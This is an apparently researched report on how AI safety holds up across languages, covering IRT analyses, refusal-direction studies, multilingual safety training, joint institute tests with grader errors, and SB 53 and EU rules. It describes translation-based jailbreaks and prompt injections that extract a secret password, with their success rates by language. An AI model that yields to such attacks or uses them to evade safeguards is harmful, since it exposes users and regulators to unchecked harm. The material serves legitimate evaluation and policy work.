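Their direct test of the pretraining explanation is less convincing. They repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same.

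Leaving out irrelevant answers also makes the low-resource results look worse for users than they were. Only 36.8% of the chat version's answers in those languages were relevant, compared with 90.8% in high-resource languages. When irrelevant answers are included, roughly 21% of its answers in low-resource languages and 32% of those in high-resource languages were harmful.

### Separating the causes statistically

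Outsiders can't compare Claude or Grok before and after safety training. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, instead looked for patterns in the models' answers. They borrowed item response theory from exam design, where a pupil's chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe one:

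P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder requests in general are in the other language.
- τ is any extra difficulty of that one request in that language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

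Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili. The method attributes the failure to γ if most models do badly on most Swahili requests, to δ if only this model does badly in Swahili, and to τ if models that handle other Swahili requests well do badly on this one.

The effect of one of these terms could easily be mistaken for the effect of another, so the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero in English. They also used 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language as fixed points, and kept the estimate of τ close to zero unless the data clearly supported a different value.

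Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at several randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with each of two human graders about which were safe at least 93% of the time.

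English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain Grok's results. When Zhang and colleagues removed answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language, its unsafe rates changed by less than one percentage point. The check was lenient, though, because it counted any engagement with the content as understanding. The researchers don't know why English had the worst results, but suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

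All five companies face the same worldwide shortage of Swahili text for pretraining, yet their models show opposite patterns, so their choices in safety training probably matter too.

The τ values show that gaps also depend on the request. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the 40 fixed points were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical subjects such as theft and weapons. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so knowing both would help little in predicting which requests a model will mishandle.

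Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation, but it caused some of the most extreme cases. The Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it, and "drugs" into "medicine". An answer to the milder question may have counted as a safety failure. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number.

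The method can show where a gap is, but not what caused it. A high γ for Swahili could come from too little Swahili text, too few Swahili safety examples or both. Most of the models tested were smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for the companies' best models.

### Do models refuse in the same way in every language?

Researchers can look for causes more directly in open-weight models, because they can read the numbers a model computes as it processes a request. They average those numbers over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. They call the result a refusal direction, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more.

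*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compared refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. It also tested the effect of strengthening the English direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B while the model answered requests in other languages. Compliance (the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse) fell to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. So the model seems to have one general way of refusing, which safety training in English can strengthen for many languages.

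The same models still refused much less in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues think this is because models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests are more alike outside English, so harmful requests trigger the shared refusal mechanism less reliably. Their measurements support this only in part. In Llama 3.1 8B, these representations were further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

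Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested how much of the English signal appears in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers translated harmful English questions with software, and native speakers corrected the results. Native speakers also wrote a version of each question adapted to local culture.
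2. They gave each model harmful and harmless questions in English and the African languages, and recorded its internal numbers at the end of each question, before it wrote any answer.
3. They subtracted the average for harmless English questions from the average for harmful ones, which gave the English refusal direction.
4. They did the same subtraction in each African language.
5. They calculated how much of the English direction was present in each result. A score of 100% would mean that the full English signal was there, 0% that none of it was, and a negative score that the difference pointed the other way.

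The table gives the scores for the direct translations at one of the models' middle layers.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | -7.4% | -1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | -0.6% | -7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | -1.2% | 1.0% | -1.1% | 8.6% |

Llama in Swahili was the only combination of model and language that scored above 10%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. The models scored about the same on culturally adapted questions as on direct translations, so local references weren't the main problem.

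A low score could mean that a model barely understands the language, and native speakers found that models understood Twi and Amharic poorly. But Mistral, which scored -7.4% in Swahili, gave at least one fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request. The study shows a correlation in models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wang and colleagues claim a shared refusal direction only for languages in which models already refuse reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir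 and 43% in Tajik. The study counted every response except a refusal as compliance, so some of those responses may have been useless.

Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text. But similarity to a language with more text isn't always enough. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, yet it had the worst result of all, perhaps because it uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

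Sharing a model's internal safety pathways with high-resource languages also seems to make a language safer. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that languages that share more of these pathways start out safer and lose more safety when researchers block those pathways.

None of this work covers Claude, GPT or Gemini, because outsiders can't read those models' internal numbers. Their developers could run the Oppong experiment themselves to look for languages, among the 42 in Anthropic's exam, where safety training carries over poorly. The experiment needs good translations but no grader, so it would take fairly little work.

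### Adding safety data in a few languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in those four languages and six others left out of the safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after ordinary training on example answers, for two sets of requests.

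| Language | In the training data? | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before | PKU-SafeRLHF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7% | 3.8% | 13.4% | 9.2% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Italian | No | 14.0% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5% | 4.8% | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% | 12.2% | 5.4% |
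| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

Korean and Thai improved about as much as Arabic did, although the training data contained neither. Swahili didn't improve, and six other training methods also left it between 94% and 96% on MultiJail. Javanese got much worse on one set and slightly better on the other. Bengali improved on only one of the two sets, even though the training data included it.

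Qin and colleagues propose a different method, in which one copy of a model trains another. The first copy gets a request in both English and another language, such as Javanese, and has to reason in English before it answers in Javanese. The second copy gets only the Javanese request and learns to match the first copy's answer. The method needs translated requests but no example answers. The researchers report that it works better than the standard methods and carries over to languages outside the training data.

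Safety training can also transfer unevenly among European languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces refusal data in 12 of them, and Neuwinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that English-only refusal training transfers unevenly.

Later training can undo some of a model's safety training. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further training on harmless data made some models comply with up to four times as many harmful requests. The effect depended on both the language of the new data and the language of the test, so a company that adapts a model and tests it only in English could miss an increase in harmful responses in other languages.

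### Predicting an eighth language

Zhang and colleagues hid one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe result from the hidden language, their method ranked the pair correctly 87.5% of the time on average. Ranking by each model's overall safety rate was correct 70.1% of the time, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

This result is of limited use for judging an untested language. The score measures ranking, so it could be just as high if every model failed twice as often as forecast. The method can indicate which models and requests are most likely to fail in an eighth language, but this test doesn't show that it can predict how often. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a simple average for each request, so much of its advantage may come from knowing which requests are hard in every language.

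Testing in English alone is a poor guide to a model's level of risk. Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open-weight models on 200 harmful requests and their translations, covering 60 languages in all. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave them to 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones. Qwen3.5 27B's rate was at or below 0.5% for both.

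Testing several languages is a better guide to the untested ones than testing just one, but still not a reliable one. Meta's supported languages for Llama 3.1 included French, German, Italian and Spanish. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 8B version complied with 2.3% to 3.5% of harmful requests in those four. The rates were similar in two unsupported languages, Dutch (3.0%) and Russian (3.8%), but far higher in Japanese (25.0%) and Korean (29.2%), which are also unsupported but have plenty of text. Japanese and Korean were also the two worst languages after Yoruba in the other two models in that comparison.

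Anthropic's list is better than Meta's in this respect because it includes Korean, Arabic and Chinese, which Meta did not support for Llama 3.1. If Claude did well in all seven languages on it, it would probably do about as well in Spanish, Portuguese, German and Dutch, and fairly well in Japanese and Indonesian. Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit this pattern, with a small loss of safety in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and a very poor result in Yoruba.

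The prediction is weakest for languages with little text, especially those without a close, well-resourced relative that uses the same script. Even perfect scores in Anthropic's seven languages wouldn't show how quickly Claude's safety declines as text becomes scarce. Adding Yoruba or Tajik would reveal more about that than adding Spanish. A wide spread among the seven scores would also be a reason for caution about untested languages.

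## How far can a safety score in another language be trusted?

A safety score in another language can be wrong because translation changed the prompts or because the grader misjudged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the most detailed public check on both, a joint test with government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Errors that frequent could easily hide a gap of a few percentage points between two languages or produce a false one.

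### How the institutes ran the test

The institutes published their first findings in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the full procedure:

1. The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing sets: 251 on jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. They translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili (Swahili), Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set, but the total still came to more than 6,000 new prompts.
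3. Singapore's institute sent the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages.
4. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal.
5. Reviewers at the institutes graded the answers in their own languages and recorded why they disagreed with the automated grader.
6. Where the two verdicts differed, the final score used the human one.

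Both tested models date from 2024, so the scores say little about current models. The method and the errors it exposed are more useful.

### Results by harm and language

On average, reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, but none by more than about 10 to 15 points.

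Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Many of these prompts were prompt injections, such as an attempt to make the model reveal a password it had been told to keep secret. Japan's institute found that injections worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

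In most languages, the models scored highest on protecting intellectual property. On privacy, they scored lower in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Averages hid some of these differences. Overall scores in French and English differed by only about one point, but in French both models scored 6 to 8 points higher on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points lower on prompt injections.

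The table shows how often the human and automated graders disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These figures measure how often grades disagreed, not how often answers were harmful. Some of the disagreements may be over whether an answer was a refusal, since France's institute reports 97% agreement on whether French answers were acceptable.

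Many answers weren't in the language of the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. On one of the Japanese prompt sets, 62% of answers were in English. Another set of prompts was in Cantonese, and one model answered half of them in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. A "Telugu" score can therefore be mostly a score for English answers, which wouldn't show how safe the model is when it writes in Telugu.

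### What goes wrong in translation

Translation can change a prompt's meaning. One harmless prompt asked for the English word "Hello" in Spanish, but the Malay version changed "Hello" to "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. A test of over-refusal could have counted this refusal against the model, although the mistake was in the translated prompt.

In another Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it. A model that complies hasn't necessarily failed the original test, and a grader who sees only the Malay version may have no reason to object.

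Even an accurate translation can sound unlike anything a real user would write, which the Frontier Model Forum calls translationese. The Farsi prompts, for example, were formal, although people often chat much less formally. The translators also left names like Jane Smith unchanged, as instructed, which put left-to-right English names inside right-to-left Farsi sentences. This mixture can confuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

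Translated prompts also miss harms with no English counterpart, such as a scam built around a Kenyan mobile-money service, and they can include harms that don't apply locally. One prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but Canada's institute pointed out that the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* summarises a study by the AI company Cohere and Google, which found that flaws in translated prompts can distort results. The study recommends writing prompts in the target language where possible, and documenting the translation's quality where it isn't. But prompts written separately for each language may differ in difficulty, which makes scores hard to compare. A developer could use a carefully checked translated set to compare languages and a second set written by native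 speakers to look for local harms.

### What automated graders miss

The automated grader and the human reviewer disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

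Japan's institute published the full comparison for 400 answers from each model.

| Japanese answers | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, according to the automated grader | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers that the grader missed | 40 (49%) | 19 (63%) |

The automated grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors on this question made the models look safer. It judged 10.3% of the first model's answers unacceptable, while people judged 20.3% unacceptable.

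The grader also missed most refusals in the first model's answers, recognising only 67 of the 152 that people found. In Farsi, it missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer, and Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would sound rude. An over-refusal rate based on its judgements would be too low.

In Kiswahili, the grader made some errors in the opposite direction, marking some safe answers as unsafe and counting more refusals than people did. A developer therefore can't correct the scores in every language by the same amount.

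Human verdicts aren't perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Farsi and Telugu results each depended on one person. In one case, the French and English answers were similar, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

The high disagreement in Japanese could therefore partly reflect stricter reviewers. The grader's errors in Japanese probably don't explain all of it, since so many of the answers were in English. The reviewers could also see the automated verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. If so, the table understates how often independent reviewers would have disagreed.

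### How grader errors can reverse a comparison

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in each of two languages. The grader misses 30% of the harmful answers in language A and 10% in language B, and never flags a harmless one. With 1,000 requests in each language, the results would be:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the grader misses | 15 | 5 |
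| Harmful answers the grader reports | 35 | 45 |
| Reported harmful rate | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Language A looks safer only because the grader is worse at it. The developer might then fund more safety training in language B, although both languages need it equally.

False alarms can have the opposite effect. If the grader also flagged 2% of the harmless answers in language A, it would add 19 false alarms to the 35 real cases, and the measured rate would be 5.4%. Language A would then look less safe than language B. When harmful answers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can change the result a lot because it applies to so many harmless answers.

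Something similar seems to have happened in the joint test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages. Human review found errors in the results for several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. An institute that relied on the automated scores could have concluded that language made little difference.

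Today's graders are probably better, since the best models now understand many more languages well. But accepting an answer because it contains a warning isn't a comprehension problem, and the 2025 grader did it in English too. In a more recent test in African languages, Akinode and colleagues also found that native speakers judged more of GPT-5.2's answers harmful than an automated grader did.

### What developers disclose about their graders

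DeepSeek reports more than 95% agreement between its grader and people, but only for Chinese and English. A grader with 95% agreement can still be poor at catching unacceptable answers. In the Japanese results above, the automated grader agreed with people on whether 95% of the second model's answers were acceptable, but missed 63% of the unacceptable ones. Agreement was high because most of the answers were acceptable.

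DeepSeek's figure is more reassuring, because about a quarter of R1's answers in Chinese and English were unsafe. If a similar share of the answers that people checked were unsafe, the grader can't have missed more than about a fifth of the unsafe ones. The figure still doesn't show how well the grader judged answers in a language such as Swahili.

OpenAI and Google describe grader checks that aren't specific to any language. Anthropic checked a Claude grader for language bias, but not on harmful requests. Any of these companies may have checked its safety graders in every test language without publishing the results.

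Grader errors matter less when the reported violation rate is close to zero. Even if xAI's grader had missed half of Grok 4.20's violations on plain harmful requests, the reported rate of 0.00 would still mean a true rate under 1%. Errors matter more for Claude Fable 5.1, whose reported harmless response rate on the API is 94.67%. If the grader missed 30% of harmful answers and flagged no harmless ones, the true harmless rate would be about 92.4%. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, though, so its errors may well make Claude look less safe than it is.

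The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating automated graders separately in each language and reporting how often reviewers disagree. To do this, a developer could collect answers that several people agree are harmful or harmless, have native speakers translate them, and run the grader on every version. It could then publish a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each language. The translations would need careful checking, but the grader would see the same answers in every language, so differences in the tested model's behaviour wouldn't affect the comparison.

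### Later joint tests

The institutes ran another joint test in July 2025, this time on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The nine languages included Hindi but not Malay or Cantonese.

On average, the two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks. A model could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools, as well as by responding harmfully, so these figures don't show how often the models' responses were harmless. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only for one of the models.

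Two automated graders marked the results, and both did worse than the grader in the earlier test. Depending on the language, people disagreed with one of them on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. The institutes had kept the automated verdicts off the main sheet that reviewers used, which may explain part of the increase in disagreement. Judging an agent is also harder because the grader has to follow a series of actions as well as read an answer.

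Translation also caused new problems. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, the tool could fail. The agent might then look harmless or incompetent because of a translation error.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published test by the full network. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the July test, but that the published records don't show it running any models. The institutes that led the tests also built the grading tools, which worked worst in languages such as Kiswahili. The researchers don't claim that this division of work caused the grading errors, and a shortage of Telugu and Kiswahili training text could explain many of them. But Kiswahili speakers are well placed to notice a bad Kiswahili grader, so it would be sensible to give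 them more control over grading.

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal tests. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

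Singapore and South Korea have also run a smaller test together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) examined how three agents handled sensitive data in 12 routine tasks. The grading method would suit a multilingual test, although the study didn't aim to compare languages. If an agent never sent an email, for instance, the graders marked whether the email leaked anything as "not applicable" instead of safe, and they tracked how often this happened. A multilingual test could treat garbled or off-topic answers in Telugu the same way, so that they didn't raise the model's harmless response rate.

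## What do laws and voluntary commitments say about languages?

None of the American, European, South Korean or Indian rules on frontier AI described here explicitly requires a developer to state which languages it used in its safety tests. California's law comes closest, by requiring developers to list the languages a model supports. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models doesn't mention human languages, although a regulator could use some of its general wording to ask about them. The most direct promise on languages is voluntary, and several frontier developers made it in New Delhi in February 2026.

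### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report on their website by the time they release such a model. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists seven items for the report, including "The languages supported by the frontier model."

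The law doesn't define "supported", and its rules on transparency reports don't require developers to say which languages they tested. A company could list 100 languages as supported after testing the model's safety in one.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, but not to state the language of those assessments. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a CBRN weapon, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The summaries therefore cover tests for which developers usually don't name a language. They leave out most everyday harms, such as advice on drugs or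 self-harm, for which some developers name languages.

A developer can comply with SB 53 by putting the required information in its system card. The law doesn't prescribe a format, so a broad statement may be enough, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude works in most world languages.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its models. The summaries for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 list each model's release date, inputs and outputs, but have no entry for supported languages. The full system cards or another page could include this information, so the omission isn't evidence of a violation.

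SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could have a legal problem if it announced that its biology classifier worked in every supported language after testing it only in English. Not mentioning languages would probably be safer, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave them out.

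The law could still make a voluntary promise about languages enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company's framework committed it to testing safeguards in Arabic and Hindi, skipping Hindi could break the law.

Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute was not about languages, but Fortune described it as a possible first test of the law, with potential fines in the millions of dollars.

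### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to document the results. These requirements don't mention human languages. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires training and testing data to take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models like Claude or GPT.

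Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these companies. The 40-page chapter specifies details as small as the encryption strength for stored models, but it never mentions human languages.

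Some of its general wording could still apply to them. The table shows how a regulator might use that wording to ask about a language such as Greek.

| Part of the chapter | Wording | Possible implication for Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.1 | Evaluations must have "external validity" | English results may not predict how the model behaves in Greek |
| Appendix 3.2 | Testers must match "the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Attackers can translate their prompts into Greek, so testers should too |
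| Appendix 3.2 | Evaluations must "match the expected use context" | A company that expects Greek users should test in Greek |
| Appendix 3.3 | Companies must test safeguards at an appropriate "breadth and depth" | A company that relies on a classifier should check that it works in Greek |
| Measure 7.1 | Reports must describe how the model "is expected to be used" | The description could include the languages of its users |
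| Measure 7.3 | Reports must describe "how the evaluations were conducted" | The description could include the languages of the prompts |

The wording about misuse gives a regulator the best argument for testing in languages other than English. Translating a request is one of the easiest ways to attack a model, and outside researchers have shown repeatedly that it can work. A company that tested its safeguards only in English would struggle to argue that its tests matched what a real attacker can do.

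The wording about expected use is weaker support. Its examples are tool access and "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it carry out longer tasks, so a company could argue that the passage concerns technical set-up, not language. The European Commission has read the passage fairly broadly, citing it among the rules that cover AI agents. But the chapter refers to agents and tool use in several places, so applying the passage to agents takes much less interpretation than applying it to Greek.

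Even on a generous reading, the chapter covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies must assess four of these, which are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, and must consider whether their models pose others, for instance to public mental health. A company would have to test its model's answers about eating disorders in Greek only if it identified a systemic risk of that kind.

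A model can also qualify for lighter duties if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks. If those benchmarks were all in English, a model could meet this condition even if it were much more capable than the earlier one in Greek.

### What an EU regulator can find out

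The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets much more information than the public does. Companies that sign the chapter must give the office a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market, though the office can allow a short delay. The companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal which languages a company used even if the report never named them, but five samples could easily miss some. If 10% of the prompts in a test were in languages other than English, the chance that all five samples were in English would be 59%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 that chance would fall to about 0.5%.

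The AI Office could also ask signatories for the detailed description of their evaluations, which they must keep for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and provide on request. According to the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), this measure covers the extra documentation the AI Act requires for the most capable models.

Users may still not learn which languages a company tested. Signatories have to publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary can be high-level. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California's disclosures, by contrast, are public. So the public may see a list of supported languages under Californian law, while the EU regulator can find out which ones the company tested.

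The chapter also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A university in Athens, for example, could apply for access and test a model in Greek if it met the company's published selection criteria.

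According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can, under the law's timetable, start requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

In 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in another way.

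### The companies' own frameworks

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework for both California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It doesn't mention human languages. It covers the same four risks as the EU chapter and describes how OpenAI tests models, sets risk levels and decides whether to release them.

In its framework, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. This allows for the possibility that a model is more capable in Russian than an English test showed, although OpenAI's stated reason is progress in tools and testing techniques, not language.

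OpenAI also believes that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation better than testing beforehand. If OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring, its protection against a propaganda campaign in Indonesian will depend on how well its monitoring works in Indonesian, which the framework doesn't address.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company describes the risks the framework covers, its tiered system for judging abilities, and its approach to safeguards. Anthropic's separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic could put a promise about test languages in either document, but the promise would probably be easier to enforce under SB 53 if it were in the compliance framework.

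Gaps in the EU chapter can easily carry over into company documents. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for developers to adapt, based primarily on that chapter. A company that starts from such a template would have to add languages on its own initiative.

### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments came out of the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The article doesn't mention xAI or any Chinese developer.

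The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments consist of two voluntary commitments (Fortune, 2026). The first is to produce anonymised and aggregated evidence on how people use AI. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* says this evidence is meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Companies could meet the commitment with figures by country or occupation. Figures by language would be more useful for deciding which languages to test, but the commitment as described doesn't require them.

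The second commitment is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Companies will work with governments to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, according to India's IT ministry, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

Tech Policy Press called this a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to conduct multilingual evaluations. The ministry's wording is weaker, because a company could satisfy it by helping to build a Tamil dataset, without running it on its own models or publishing the results. The stated aim is for AI systems to be effective in more languages, so giving a model an exam in Tamil would fit the commitment just as well as testing how it handles harmful requests. The quoted wording doesn't name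 any languages or set a deadline.

Anthropic describes how it is meeting the commitment on a page last updated in July 2026. It writes that it evaluates Claude's abilities and behaviour "across many languages and cultural contexts". It also reports that it increasingly uses prompts written by native speakers, native-speaker judgement and culturally grounded tasks. These methods improve on translated prompts, but Anthropic doesn't name the languages there or say which tests use the new methods.

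Anthropic's system cards are more specific than this page. They name the seven languages used in the company's harmful-request tests, although neither SB 53 nor the EU chapter requires Anthropic to list them. Anthropic could therefore drop the list from its next card without breaking an explicit rule in either.

The Frontier Model Forum cited the New Delhi commitments in its July 2026 brief on weapons and hacking tests. It recommended reporting results separately by language, type of harm and testing method, and called for shared standards on what developers disclose. The Forum's four founders all signed the commitments, but the cards for Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, published in August and September, gave no safety results by language. The companies had little time to change their testing programmes, so cards from 2027 will be a fairer measure of whether they follow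 the Forum's advice.

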